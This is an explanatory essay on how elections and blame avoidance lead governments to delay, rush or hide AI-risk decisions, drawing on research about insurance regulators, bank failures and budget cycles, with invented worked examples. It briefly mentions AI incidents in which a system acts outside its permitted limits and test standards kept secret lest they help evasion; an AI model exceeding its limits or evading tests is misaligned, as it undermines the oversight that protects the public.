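# How electoral calendars and blame avoidance shape government decisions on AI risk

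## AI risk decisions, elections and blame: the background

Governments have to decide whether to pass laws on the dangers of artificial intelligence, when to act on a model that looks dangerous, and what to tell the public after an accident. In a democracy, the people who make these decisions, or who appoint those who do, also have to win elections. Political scientists and economists have studied how this affects policy in other fields for about fifty years. Their work includes research on electoral cycles (regular changes in policy, spending or enforcement that follow election dates) and blame avoidance (the choices officials make, before or after a bad outcome, to escape responsibility for it). The question is whether this research can predict when a government will rush a decision about AI, delay it, or hide what it knows.

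Earlier research partly supports the idea that elections and blame avoidance lead officials to delay, rush or hide decisions. The evidence is firmest for delay, mainly where the law lets officials choose when to act. *Do elections delay regulatory action?* (Leverty and Grace, 2018) found that US regulators were 78 per cent less likely to intervene in a failing insurance company in the year before an election. Whether officials rush or hide decisions depends more on the setting. Governments have so far made too few decisions about AI, over too few elections, for anyone to estimate a similar effect. The older research therefore suggests what to expect in AI policy, but a political motive is one possible explanation to weigh against others.

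### The decisions and who takes them

| Decision | Who takes it in the United States | Distance from voters |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a law | Congress, with the president's signature | None; voters elect both |
| Issuing a rule or order | An agency head, or the president by executive order | One or two steps for an agency, none for the president |
| Testing a model or holding it back | Federal agencies test; the developer normally decides on release | Several steps |
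| Investigating an AI incident | An agency, a prosecutor or a congressional committee, depending on the harm | Varies |
| Warning the public | The president, a cabinet secretary or an agency | None to several steps |

An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system causes harm, breaks into a system or acts outside its permitted limits. In parliamentary countries, ministers make many of the same decisions and answer to a legislature that can remove them.

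A small centre within the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It began 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and was later renamed CAISSI. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It does not list blocking a release or investigating an incident among the centre's tasks, though NIST has published practices for incident readiness and response. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

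An executive order of June 2026 added a classified testing track, in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the test standard and decides which models meet it (Mingyan Liu, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model that meets the standard before they first release it to outside partners. Participation is voluntary, so ordinarily the company holds the model back, not the government.

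The officials who test AI models are formally far removed from voters, but they can be closer to the White House in practice. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams, in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, noted that the order gives the White House chief of staff a specific role in designating the models it covers. In PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). None of this establishes that anyone altered a test to help a campaign, but a president's electoral worries can reach a testing laboratory only through a channel of this kind.

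### Rush, delay and hide

People use all three words loosely, and often as accusations. The definitions below are meant to let an outsider classify a case from dates and documents. They rely on the pre-election window, the period before a vote, usually 12 months, in which researchers compare behaviour with other times.

A government rushes when it acts earlier, or with less checking, than it would on the same problem far from an election. To classify a decision as rushed, a researcher needs the date of the action, a record of the checks, and a comparable case from outside the pre-election period. Suppose an agency normally allows sixty days for comment on technical rules, but six weeks before a vote it issues a rule on AI voice cloning after nine days of comment and without testing the detection software the rule requires. The agency rushed if the threat was no more urgent than in earlier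 cases that got the full sixty days.

Delay means putting off an action that the known facts already call for. To identify it, the coder looks for a standard, when officials knew the facts met it, and when they acted. For example, suppose a ministry has a written threshold for suspending a model from public services. In June, its laboratory reports that a model has crossed the threshold. The minister doesn't sign the suspension until November, a week after polling day, and nobody has run a new test in between.

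Hiding means withholding information about a risk or failure, choosing not to collect it, undercounting cases, or timing the information's release strategically. The evidence is a gap between what officials knew and what they published. For example, a health department might learn in September that an AI booking system has misdirected 400 patients, but count only the 12 who complained and publish that figure on the Friday after the election.

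These labels describe conduct rather than motives. A coder can establish that the minister waited five months even if the reason is unknown. It might be a lawsuit, a staff shortage or an honest disagreement about the laboratory's methods.

### Slow work and justified secrecy

US federal rules can take years or even decades, but procedural hurdles explain much of that time, so a long wait is not enough to show political delay. Researchers also need to test whether the pace changes with political conditions when the difficulty of the work does not. Potter's *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* did this using more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. Rules slowed significantly when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency writing them, and the complexity of the rules did not account for it. The agencies were protecting their rules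 from politicians, but the same method can be used to test whether governments delay decisions to protect politicians from voters.

Leverty and Grace had another way of ruling out ordinary congestion. Insurance departments had as many solvency staff before elections as at other times, and carried out as many routine examinations. Only the examinations that a commissioner specially requests followed the electoral calendar, although the number of firms that qualified for one did not change with it. A department that was simply busy would be unlikely to produce that pattern. A coder therefore learns very little from knowing that an AI rule took eighteen months to draft, but rather more from knowing that the draft was finished and sat for the last five of those months.

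If a model finds a flaw in widely used software and no repair exists yet, publishing the details helps attackers before users can protect themselves, so it is sound practice to tell the software's maker first and the public later. In 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its AI model Mythos after announcing that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The June order's review before release has a related purpose, which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes as the timely repair of any flaws that testers detect. Silence becomes hiding only when it continues after the flaw is repaired or covers other facts, such as an agency having ignored a warning about the flaw.

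Secret test standards are a harder case, because parts of such a document might help someone evade the tests. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Liu objects that when one official both writes and applies the classified standard, nobody outside has the standing to catch errors. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, as independent assessors. They could challenge the official's decisions while keeping the details secret.

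### Electoral cycles, blame and credit

The modern study of electoral cycles starts with the economist William Nordhaus, who argued in 1975 that governments reduce unemployment before an election, accepting higher inflation, and impose austerity afterwards. In a survey of the field, *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, Dubois (2016) reduces the idea to two periods with an election at the end. The government cares about V₁/(1+ρ) + V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are its gains or losses in voter support in each period and ρ is a "forgetting rate". If ρ is 0.5, a measure that loses three points of support counts as a loss of only two if taken in the first period, but three if taken in the second. The government therefore has reason to take unpopular measures early. Early tests of the theory split about evenly, and some later ones found little effect. Bee and Moulton (2015), in *Political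 Budget Cycles in U.S. Municipalities*, found no election-year change in total spending or taxes across 268 US cities, only a 0.7 per cent rise in municipal jobs. Dubois also separates these opportunistic cycles from partisan ones, which arise because a newly elected party has different policy goals. An AI rule that appears three months after a change of government may therefore be the new government's own policy rather than a decision delayed until after the election.

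Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters have a negativity bias and give more weight to real or potential losses than to gains. Lockwood and Rockey (2020), in *Negative Voters?*, found this asymmetry in US elections for state governor. The vote share of the governor's party fell markedly when unemployment had risen over the previous two years, but rose little or not at all when unemployment had fallen. They also cite Danish research in which support for the government was about three times as sensitive to a worsening economy as to an improving one.

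That ratio raises the chance of success an official needs before acting. Suppose an intervention against an AI model could turn out well or badly, by equal amounts. If voters weigh the two outcomes equally, the official gains politically from acting once the chance of success passes 50 per cent. If they weigh the bad outcome three times as heavily, the chance must exceed 75 per cent. Between 50 and 75 per cent, a cautious politician does nothing, unless voters also punish inaction, as they might after a public warning.

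How much the bias affects voting is disputed. In *Risky business?*, Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2020) compared changes in pensions and unemployment protection with polls on government support, in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957. Governments generally lost support after cuts and gained it after expansions, in roughly equal amounts, except in the case of Danish unemployment benefits. In years with both cuts and expansions, the gain in support matched or exceeded the loss. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the bias does not carry over directly into voting intentions, not that it doesn't exist. Voters may also notice a benefit paid into their bank account more easily than a disaster that an AI regulator prevented.

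Their result supports the theory of credit claiming, in which officials take visible action, such as holding a signing ceremony or imposing a ban, so that voters attribute a good outcome to them. But credit claiming gives officials a reason to act before a vote, while blame avoidance often gives them a reason to wait, so together the two theories could explain any timing. If a government acted in the month before a November election, researchers could say it wanted credit, and if it waited until December, they could say it feared blame. Testing the theories is worthwhile only if researchers make their prediction first and base it on features of the case, such as who would bear the burden of action and how soon they would feel it.

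### Telling a calendar effect from coincidence

If enforcement drops before an election, the election may have caused the drop, or something else may have happened at the same time. It is very hard to tell which when a government can choose its election date, since it will tend to call the vote when conditions suit it, and those same conditions may shape policy. Fixed dates remove that difficulty because an event such as a bank failure cannot move a vote that the law set years before.

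Fukumoto, Horiuchi and Tanaka (2019), in *Treated Politicians, Treated Voters*, point out that even fixed four-yearly national elections can coincide with economic swings unrelated to politics. They therefore compare places that vote at different times. All Japanese municipalities held their first elections under the present system in April 1947, on four-year terms. Mergers, resignations and deaths later moved many of them off that schedule, so that on 27 April 2003 only 21.3 per cent elected a mayor and 52.2 per cent an assembly. Whether a town voted that day was close to random, so the towns that did not vote could be used to estimate what the others would have done without an election. Total and capital spending rose before mayoral elections, tax revenue did not change, and assembly elections had no such effect.

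American insurance allows a similar comparison, because states regulate insurers and set their own election dates. In the working paper behind their study, *Do Elections Delay Regulatory Action?* (2013), Leverty and Grace list 33 states that elect the relevant official, the governor or the insurance commissioner, at the midterms, nine that do so in presidential years and five in odd years. States without a coming vote serve as the comparison group. A seasonal pattern could still look like an electoral effect, because insurers file their annual reports in the first quarter and elections usually fall in November. To test for that, Leverty and Grace randomly gave each state another state's election calendar and reran the analysis, repeating this 1,000 times. If the filing season explained the result, the shuffled calendars would have produced a similar one. The true calendar had produced a coefficient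 of −1.73, where a negative number means fewer interventions before elections. The shuffled calendars produced an average of −0.12, and 99 per cent of their coefficients were above −0.88.

Researchers can also use staggered elections to study when governments adopt new policies. *Policy Diffusion Through Elections*, a working paper on municipalities that vote at different times, finds that they follow their neighbours' policies only around their own elections.

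Much of this work measures a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Two lines of invented figures show the idea:

- Year one: 100 failing insurers are open and regulators close 10, a hazard rate of 10 per cent.
- Year two: 90 are still open and regulators close 9, which is again 10 per cent, although the count has dropped.

If an election follows year two and the rate falls by 78 per cent, to 2.2 per cent, regulators close about two firms instead of nine, and the other seven stay open while still failing. This effect may not be visible in raw counts. Of the 260 actual interventions in the Leverty and Grace working paper, 57 fell in the year before an election and 66 in the year after, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the six months on either side, the figures were 21 and 43, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The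 hazard estimate also adjusts for each firm's finances, its state and the year, so its reliability depends on how good those adjustments are.

Federal AI policy has no comparison group of this kind. Congress, the president and federal agencies all follow one national election calendar. The November 2026 midterms were a single event, in a year when models were improving quickly and companies were disclosing AI incidents. The election or either of these developments could have caused a burst or lull in federal activity that autumn. The closest substitutes are state governments and countries that voted at other times, but they differ from the federal government in many ways besides their election dates.

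## How a coming vote changes what an official gains by acting

Federal AI policy has no clean comparison group, so any prediction about it has to rely on a theory of why a vote would change an official's behaviour, and that theory has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Economists and political scientists have built several such theories, which differ mainly in what they assume voters know and remember.

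### Voters who forget

Nordhaus's theory assumes that voters have short memories and that the government can influence the economy. In Dubois's simplified version, output is Y = Ȳ + γ(π − πᵉ), where Ȳ is the normal level of output, π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, and γ measures how strongly output responds to unexpected inflation. People expect inflation to stay at last period's rate, so a government can raise output and cut unemployment by letting inflation rise. Voters dislike both inflation and output below a target that lies above the normal level.

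In an invented example, γ is 1, the target is 2 units above normal output, and the forgetting rate is 0.5. Voters' discontent in each period is the square of output's shortfall from the target, plus twice the inflation rate. The government's best plan is to cut inflation by half a point in the first period and raise it by a full point in the second. Output falls half a unit below normal after one election and rises one unit above normal before the next.

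If voters forgot nothing, the early slump in this example would disappear, but the boom before the vote would remain. The boom raises the inflation that people expect next time, but the government ignores that harm because it comes after the election. Voters' short memories and the government's short horizon are therefore separate causes of the cycle. Inflation also ends each cycle half a point higher than it began. Nordhaus (1989) gave this upward drift and the cycle itself as the theory's two main predictions.

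Under the theory, unemployment should fall before elections. Alesina and Roubini, in *Political Cycles in OECD Economies*, tested the theory on three decades of data from 18 mostly rich countries and generally rejected it for output and unemployment. One likely reason is that workers and firms learn to expect the boom and raise wages and prices in advance, which removes the surprise that would have lifted output. Another is that no government controls unemployment directly. In 1978, the political scientist Edward Tufte suggested looking instead at tools that start quickly and clearly benefit many voters, such as transfers and tax cuts. Dubois considers the tests on such tools much more convincing.

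A minister can suspend an AI system with only a signature. In Nordhaus's theory of the political business cycle, voters forget and officials look no further than the next election. These parts of the theory also apply to AI, and neither depends on inflation.

### Voters who infer competence

A cycle can survive even when voters understand what governments are doing. In *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, Rogoff and Sibert (1988) assume that voters are rational but don't know how well the government has been running things lately. A competent government delivers the same public services for less money. Competence lasts for a while, so voters have good reason to care about it, but they see their tax bill before the election and observe competence only afterward.

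Suppose services cost 100 and the government's competence saves 10, so it needs 90 in revenue. Before the vote, it can charge only 85 in taxes to look more competent than it is. It then covers the missing 5 after the vote by creating money, which harms the economy more than collecting the 5 in taxes would. Voters expect this, so they correctly infer from a bill of 85 that the government's competence is 10. The government still can't stop undercharging, because if it charged the full 90, voters would think it was less competent, perhaps a government with a competence of 6 that had undercharged by 4. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the model's result that the government distorts its taxes even though voters aren't fooled.

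Governments of middling ability distort policy the most. The least competent government gains nothing by doing so, because voters will recognize its incompetence anyway. Somewhat better governments have to cut taxes further than a weaker rival would find worthwhile to copy. At high levels of competence, the distortion shrinks again because it wins fewer extra votes and does more damage.

All this depends on the governing party caring at least a little about public welfare. A party that cared only about winning would accept any amount of damage for a tiny gain in votes, and voters could then learn nothing from a low tax bill. Voters might also deter cheating by punishing it at later elections, but Rogoff and Sibert doubt this would work well, because the punishment would come years later and many voters would have to coordinate on it.

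The model predicts low taxes before elections, no distortion in other years, and no cycle if voters learn the government's performance before they vote. An equally strong cycle where voters already had that information would be evidence against the model. The model does not directly predict that unemployment falls before elections, so the evidence against Nordhaus does not count against it.

*Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (Rogoff, 1990) lets governments signal in several ways at once. In an early version that Rogoff and Sibert describe, voters see taxes and day-to-day spending before the election but see public investment only one period later. A government that wants to look competent therefore has reason to favour what voters can see before they vote. In AI policy, a new hotline for victims of AI fraud is visible immediately, while a better laboratory for testing models may take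 years to show results. The model would predict that money moves from the laboratory to the hotline as the vote approaches, and it would be evidence against the model if both budgets moved together.

### Following opinion against the evidence

Officials sometimes have evidence, which voters lack, that a popular policy is against voters' interests. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001), in *Leadership and Pandering*, modelled an executive in this position who wants re-election. In their model, whether the executive follows public opinion anyway depends partly on the quality of the challenger and the chance that voters will learn the policy's results before they vote.

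A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows why that chance matters so much. Voters think the popular policy has a 70 per cent chance of being right and the unpopular one 30 per cent. Half of executives are excellent and always know which is right. The other half are ordinary and have evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time. Voters assume that executives follow their evidence. They give the challenger an even chance of being excellent, and they re-elect an executive who seems more likely than that to be excellent. If an ordinary executive receives evidence for the unpopular policy, the chance that it is right rises from 30 to 63 per cent.

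If voters never learn the result, they can judge only the choice itself. Excellent executives choose the popular policy 70 per cent of the time and ordinary ones 62 per cent. An executive who chooses it therefore looks 53 per cent likely to be excellent and wins, while one who chooses the unpopular policy looks 44 per cent likely and loses. If voters do learn the result, a correct choice of either policy raises the apparent chance that the executive is excellent to 56 per cent, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. The executive therefore gains by following the evidence instead of pandering only if voters have more than a 79 per cent chance of learning the result before they vote.

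An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof and summarizes it as "When in doubt, do the popular thing." The problem is likely to arise often with rules meant to prevent rare AI disasters, because a rule that works may have no visible effect before the next election, while its costs to companies and users appear at once.

The example also shows why pandering should be worst in a close race. If the challenger is weak, with voters putting the chance that they are excellent at only 40 per cent, the executive wins with either policy unless it proves to be a mistake, and so does best by following the evidence. If voters put that chance at 60 per cent, the executive loses whatever happens and has no electoral reason to ignore the evidence. Canes-Wrone and Shotts later found a similar pattern among US presidents, according to Newswise's *Presidential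 Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*. Presidents responded most to public opinion when re-election was near, and those with approval ratings well above or below average were the most inclined to take unpopular positions.

In the example, voters never adjust to the pandering. Real voters may come to expect it, and then start to see an unpopular choice as a sign of good information. *Leadership and Pandering* allows for this sort of complication. An executive can sometimes improve the chance of re-election by choosing an unpopular policy that is in the public interest, and sometimes has reason to choose one that is both unpopular and bad for voters. So a minister who makes an unpopular choice is not necessarily well informed. It would still count against the central claim if officials followed the polls just as closely on questions that events will settle before the vote as on questions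 that events will settle years later.

### A worked example of timing

Unlike the models above, the one below deals directly with a problem that the public has not yet noticed, which is the usual situation in AI safety. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate how any government behaves.

Suppose a minister learns that an AI system for ranking benefit claims has a serious flaw. Switching it off would cause queues and lower support for the government by 2 points. If the system stays on, the flaw has a 3 per cent chance of becoming public each month, which would lower support by 8 points. The minister cares only about support on election day. If the election is n months away, the expected loss from waiting until after it is 8 × (1 − 0.97ⁿ) points.

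| Months to the vote | Chance the flaw surfaces first | Expected loss from waiting | Loss from acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30.6% | 2.45 points | 2 points | Act |
| 10 | 26.3% | 2.10 points | 2 points | Act |
| 9 | 24.0% | 1.92 points | 2 points | Wait |
| 6 | 16.7% | 1.34 points | 2 points | Wait |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.70 points | 2 points | Wait |

The switch from acting to waiting comes about nine months before the vote, when the chance of exposure falls below 2 in 8. A compromise, such as waiting a month and then acting, never helps, because the minister loses an expected 0.03 × 8 + 0.97 × 2 = 2.18 points, more than by acting at once. A minister trying to lose the fewest points would therefore deal promptly with flaws discovered early in the term and leave those discovered in the last nine months until after the vote. The fall in interventions that Leverty and Grace found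 among insurance regulators roughly fits this pattern.

The nine-month period of delay depends on the numbers assumed. If the monthly chance of exposure doubles to 6 per cent, the minister waits only in the last four months before the vote. The period also shortens, to seven months, if voters forget 5 per cent of every loss each month, because by polling day they will have partly forgotten the queues from an early shutdown.

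Almost the same figures lead a minister to rush when the public wants action. Suppose a ban on AI voice cloning would gain the government 2 points if it took effect before the vote. Testing the ban properly takes six months. An untested ban has a 3 per cent chance each month of failing in some embarrassing way, which would lose the government 8 points. With 12 months left, skipping the tests has an expected loss of 0.45 points (2 − 2.45), while testing first secures the full gain of 2, so the minister tests. With 3 months left, testing would delay the ban until after the vote and gain nothing, while skipping the tests has an expected gain of 1.30 points (2 − 0.70). The minister therefore skips the tests, even though the ban is no better understood than before.

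Officials have more reason to hide a problem when exposure is unlikely. In the example of the flawed benefits system, the minister might be able to restrict the report so tightly that the monthly chance of exposure drops from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A year before the vote, the expected loss from silence would then be only 0.47 points, against 2 for switching the system off and saying why. Even four years before the vote, the expected loss would be 1.71 points, so the minister would stay silent for a whole four-year term. If a heavier punishment for cover-ups raised the loss from exposure from 8 points to 16, the minister would still stay silent unless the vote were at least 27 months away.

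The model leaves out several other influences on the decision. A minister may switch the system off as a matter of conscience, because it is refusing money to people who need it. The law may leave the minister no choice, or it may penalise inaction. A penalty worth 1.5 points for ignoring a known flaw would make the minister act even three months before the vote, since 0.70 plus 1.50 is more than 2. A party may also support or oppose AI regulation on principle, however close the election is, and may care about its reputation long after this minister has gone.

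The most important omission is any loss after the vote. If later losses counted as much as earlier ones, the minister would act at once, because the queues would do them just as much harm after the election and the flaw might surface in the meantime. Officials who expect to stay in public life and answer for what happens next should therefore be less inclined to delay.

### How large electoral cycles are

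An incentive that looks good on paper may have little effect in practice. The largest body of evidence concerns public budgets. *Seeing the forest through the trees* (Philips, 2016) combined 1,198 estimates from 88 studies published between 2000 and 2015. Around elections, government spending and debt rose, while revenue and the budget balance fell. All four effects were statistically significant, but Philips considered them small.

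Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, were more sceptical. Across 1,037 regressions from 46 studies, they found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, but much clearer evidence that researchers report their results selectively. Cazals and Mandon's book chapter *Political Cycles*, which has the same number of estimates, describes the manipulation as limited at best, on average. It links the size of the estimates partly to country characteristics and partly to the researchers' choice of methods.

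Selective reporting can make a small effect look large. Suppose elections raise spending by 0.1 per cent of national income, and a typical study has a standard error, a measure of its imprecision, of 0.5. By the usual test, such a study finds a significant rise only if its estimate is at least about 1.0, ten times the true effect. If researchers don't publish the other results, the published average will be far too high even though nobody has falsified anything. Meta-analysts can look for this by checking whether less precise studies report larger effects.

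Philips found an effect too consistent to be chance, while Mandon and Cazals think much of the published effect comes from selection, but both meta-analyses indicate that the average cycle is not large. *Political budget cycles and election outcomes* (2013), a study of 65 democracies from 1975 to 2005, similarly found that elections hardly affected budgets in most of them. Where they did, the extra spending or tax cuts won the governing parties fairly little support.

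This should lower expectations of how much elections affect AI policy, though perhaps not as far as the budget figures imply. Many people shape a national budget, and most of it carries over from the year before, whereas a single official can hold up a suspension order by not signing it. The 78 per cent fall in insurance interventions is far larger than any effect in the budget studies. But far fewer researchers have studied regulatory delay, and selective reporting could inflate their results too.

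Recent work has moved towards narrower measures. *Political budget cycles in military expenditures* (Klomp, 2022) applies meta-analysis to military spending alone. *The political business cycle of tax reforms* (Rossel Flores, Huysmans and Ferwerda, 2024) uses monthly data from 22 democracies between 1988 and 2014 to study what governments announced rather than what they raised or spent. This makes it closer than most studies to decisions about AI rules.

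Rossel Flores and colleagues found that governments announced fewer tax cuts and fewer tax increases before elections, and more of both afterwards. If governments timed reforms to win votes, they would be expected to announce cuts before elections and increases afterwards. The fall was clearest in the last three months before the vote, and the rise in the fourth to sixth months after it. The researchers suggest that governments close to an election lack the time or the mandate to carry reforms through, although they also found some signs of strategic timing in increases to the taxes that voters notice most.

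AI rulemaking may slow before an election because the government has run out of time or because officials want to avoid blame. One way to tell is to compare popular measures with unpopular ones. If work stops on both, lack of time may be the reason. If the government finishes a popular ban on deepfakes but leaves an equally advanced rule on safety testing unfinished, blame avoidance becomes a more plausible explanation, though not the only one.

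### Where the cycles are stronger

Averages can also hide differences between countries. The signalling models predict larger cycles where voters know less, and several studies in Dubois's survey found that media access or media freedom affects the size of cycles. *Ignorance Isn't Bliss* (Janků and Libich, 2018) also attributes budget cycles to uninformed voters. In the worked example, transparency raises the monthly chance of exposure. If that chance is 0.5 per cent, the minister hides the flaw for the entire term, but if it is 3 per cent, the minister acts until nine months before the vote. Often only a few companies and officials have information about AI systems, so the chance of exposure for many AI decisions would be nearer 0.5 per cent.

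Making one decision transparent may lead governments to seek votes through another. López-Villavicencio and Oriola (2025), in *National elections and sub-national electoral cycles*, studied countries and regions of the European Union from 1995 to 2022. National elections brought higher regional spending and lower tax rates on income and wealth. Strong fiscal rules, which set numerical limits on budgets, tended to restrain the spending or have little effect on it, but they encouraged governments to cut taxes instead. This shift was stronger when the incumbent was running again. An AI law that fixed a date for publishing test results might likewise tempt a government to postpone the tests.

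The age of a democracy may matter for the same reason, since voters and journalists need time to learn what governments do before elections. *Political budget cycles in new versus established democracies* found a cycle in budget deficits across a large group of countries, but it disappeared when new democracies were excluded. Some later studies have confirmed that result and others have rejected it, and the study of 65 democracies found cycles in some established ones as well. Long experience of elections is therefore weak protection against such cycles. It may help even less with AI, because even voters in old democracies have had few chances to watch their government handle a dangerous model.

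Close races should produce the largest cycles, because a government that is 20 points ahead can lose 8 and still win. In one test Dubois describes, the approach of an election and the government's lead in the polls had a significant effect only in combination. Another found a stronger cycle in public debt in US states with close competition between the parties. Other studies found no such effect, and Rogoff and Sibert's model gives a reason to expect exceptions, since extra popularity can bring a weak government within reach of victory and so give it more reason to cheat. Dubois also cites several models in which governments that are sure to lose run up debt to limit what their successors can do.

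## Delay: regulators that wait until after the election

When an official closes a failing company, people see the harm at once, while the harm from keeping it open may not appear until after the election. The official's choice therefore resembles the minister's in the worked example, and researchers have thousands of real cases to study.

### Failing insurers

The strongest evidence comes from American insurance. In *Do elections delay regulatory action?*, Leverty and Grace followed about 3,200 property and liability insurers through 300 state elections between 1989 and 2011. They counted an intervention whenever a regulator began formal proceedings against an insurer, whether to protect its assets, rescue it or wind it up. The chance of an intervention fell by 78 per cent in the year before the insurance commissioner's election or, where the governor appoints the commissioner, the governor's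 election.

The estimate compares states that were about to vote with states that were not. The model measures each insurer's condition with the financial ratios that regulators use to spot weak insurers.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Leverty and Grace's 2013 working paper put the fall at between 51 and 71 per cent, depending on the sample and the statistical model. The result held when they allowed for recessions, private credit ratings and the arrival of a new commissioner. The last check matters because voters may replace a commissioner who is slow to spot failures with a more competent one, who would then intervene more often after the election even if nobody had delayed.

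According to the university's announcement of *Do elections delay regulatory action?*, examinations that commissioners specially request were about 44 per cent less frequent in the year before an election than in the year after. Other examinations did not become rarer, so a shortage of staff does not explain the fall either. A commissioner who doesn't request an examination also avoids finding out that a company has failed, so delay can become a way of hiding failures.

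In the same announcement, Leverty called an intervention "basically an admission that a firm has failed on a regulator's watch". Grace gave a similar explanation in Fox School's *How Election Cycles Affect Insurance* (2018), adding that commissioners fear a black mark on their record when they run for higher office. Lobbying could also explain the timing, because a failing insurer's owners, employees and customers have strong reasons to lobby against closing it, and a commissioner might give in to them before an election.

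Waiting until after an election probably made insurer failures more expensive. Leverty and Grace estimated that it added 40 to 48 cents to the cost of a failure for every dollar of assets the insurer had held beforehand. A failing insurer keeps paying its managers and staff while it stays open. When its money runs out, healthy insurers have to pay its claims, and they pass much of the cost on to their own customers and to taxpayers. Leverty and Grace call this evidence only suggestive, and the insurers whose closure was delayed past an election may have been costlier to wind up anyway. Delays were greater under elected commissioners than appointed ones, and smaller once the law required regulators to act when an insurer's capital fell to a set level.

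### Failing banks

The insurance study followed an earlier one on banks, *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005), which covered large private banks in 21 emerging markets. About a quarter of these banks failed within seven years in the 1990s. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one, even after accounting for early elections, a new party in power and loans from the International Monetary Fund.

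Their sample contained only about 40 failed banks. In *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, Liu and Ngo (2014) used 1,966 US bank failures from 1976 to 2010 for their main analysis. They found that a bank was about 45 per cent less likely to fail in the year before its state elected a governor.

Liu and Ngo's raw counts do not show this fall, because two banking crises happened to put many failures in pre-election years. From 1976 to 2012, 850 banks and savings institutions failed in the year before a governor's election and 783 in the year after. Outside the crises, the counts were 145 before and 206 after. The 45 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the model's adjustments for economic conditions and each bank's health. The insurance result is more robust, because insurers did not fail in such large waves and because the states alone regulate them. Federal agencies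 share the supervision of banks, so a governor has less influence over when one closes.

One of Liu and Ngo's cases shows how politicians can delay a bank closure. In January 2009, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, tried to seize AmTrust, a savings institution in Cleveland. An Ohio congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure. When the FDIC took over that December, AmTrust's common equity had fallen by $667 million in a year, and the failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion. But Ohio's next election for governor was not until November 2010, so the case is weak evidence that an approaching vote caused the delay.

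Researchers disagree about whether close races make delay worse. In insurance, the working paper reported that interventions fell by 84 per cent before the closest elections and 49 per cent before the rest. For banks, Liu and Ngo found that closeness made no significant difference. The whole average effect came from states where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the legislature, and there the fall more than doubled. They suggest that a governor with little opposition has less to gain from delaying a failure but can delay it with less political damage. A close race may therefore give officials more reason to delay, while one-party control may make delay easier.

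Evidence from Russia casts some doubt on blame as the motive. *The politics of bank failures in Russia* (Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues, 2022) used monthly data on more than 1,400 banks around four presidential elections and found that failures were less likely in the 12 months before a vote. If officials were protecting the president, the fall should have been largest among the banks whose failure would do the most political damage. It was not, and Fungáčová and colleagues call their evidence mixed.

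German savings banks are a different case, because elections held back their rescue. Municipalities own these banks, and the mayor or county administrator usually chairs the board. When a bank gets into trouble, local politicians can rescue it with taxpayers' money. Otherwise the regional association of savings banks steps in with a restructuring plan, and the local politicians may lose control of the bank. *The Political Economy of Bank Bailouts* (Bian, Haselmann and colleagues, 2016) examined 148 banks in distress between 1994 and 2010. Local politicians were about 30 per cent less likely to put in public money in the year before an election than in the year after, although the distress did not follow the electoral calendar.

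The banks that local politicians rescued were restructured less and later performed worse than those the association supported. An approaching election may therefore have left some banks with a better rescuer. The association dealt with the banks that the politicians left alone, so this was not delay, and a drop in official activity before a vote is not always harmful.

### Rules and everyday enforcement

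In *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation*, Müller (2019) studied 221 elections in 58 countries from 2000 to 2014. Before an election, regulators were less likely to raise the amount of capital that banks must hold against mortgages, consumer credit and similar loans. Raising it makes banks safer but can make loans harder to get. The pattern was stronger when credit and the economy were growing quickly, and also when the outcome of the election was uncertain.

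The cycle still appeared when Müller compared quarters of the same year in the same country, so a country's general direction that year cannot explain it. Müller also found no evidence that bank lobbying or uncertainty about future economic policy was responsible. Independent central banks seemed to resist electoral pressure when they set interest rates, but independence made little difference to these capital rules. However, the rules rarely changed. Brazil changed its requirements most often, but only nine times in 15 years, and databases of such rules often give different dates for the same change.

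The increases missing before the election did not seem to come afterward either, though Müller calls this evidence only suggestive. If that is right, regulation becomes permanently looser. A regulator who waits until after the vote may find that the boom has ended and that tightening would worsen a downturn.

Everyday enforcement also slows before elections. *Gubernatorial Elections Decrease State-level Regulatory Actions of Investment Advisers* (Berenberg-Gossler and Pina) covers 9,750 actions against US investment advisers between 1990 and 2019. State regulators took fewer actions from about four months before an election for governor. Actions by federal regulators and the industry's own disciplinary bodies in the same states did not fall. Elections for the US Senate made no difference. A seasonal lull or a drop in misconduct would probably have affected all three groups of regulators,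 so the cause appears to be specific to state government.

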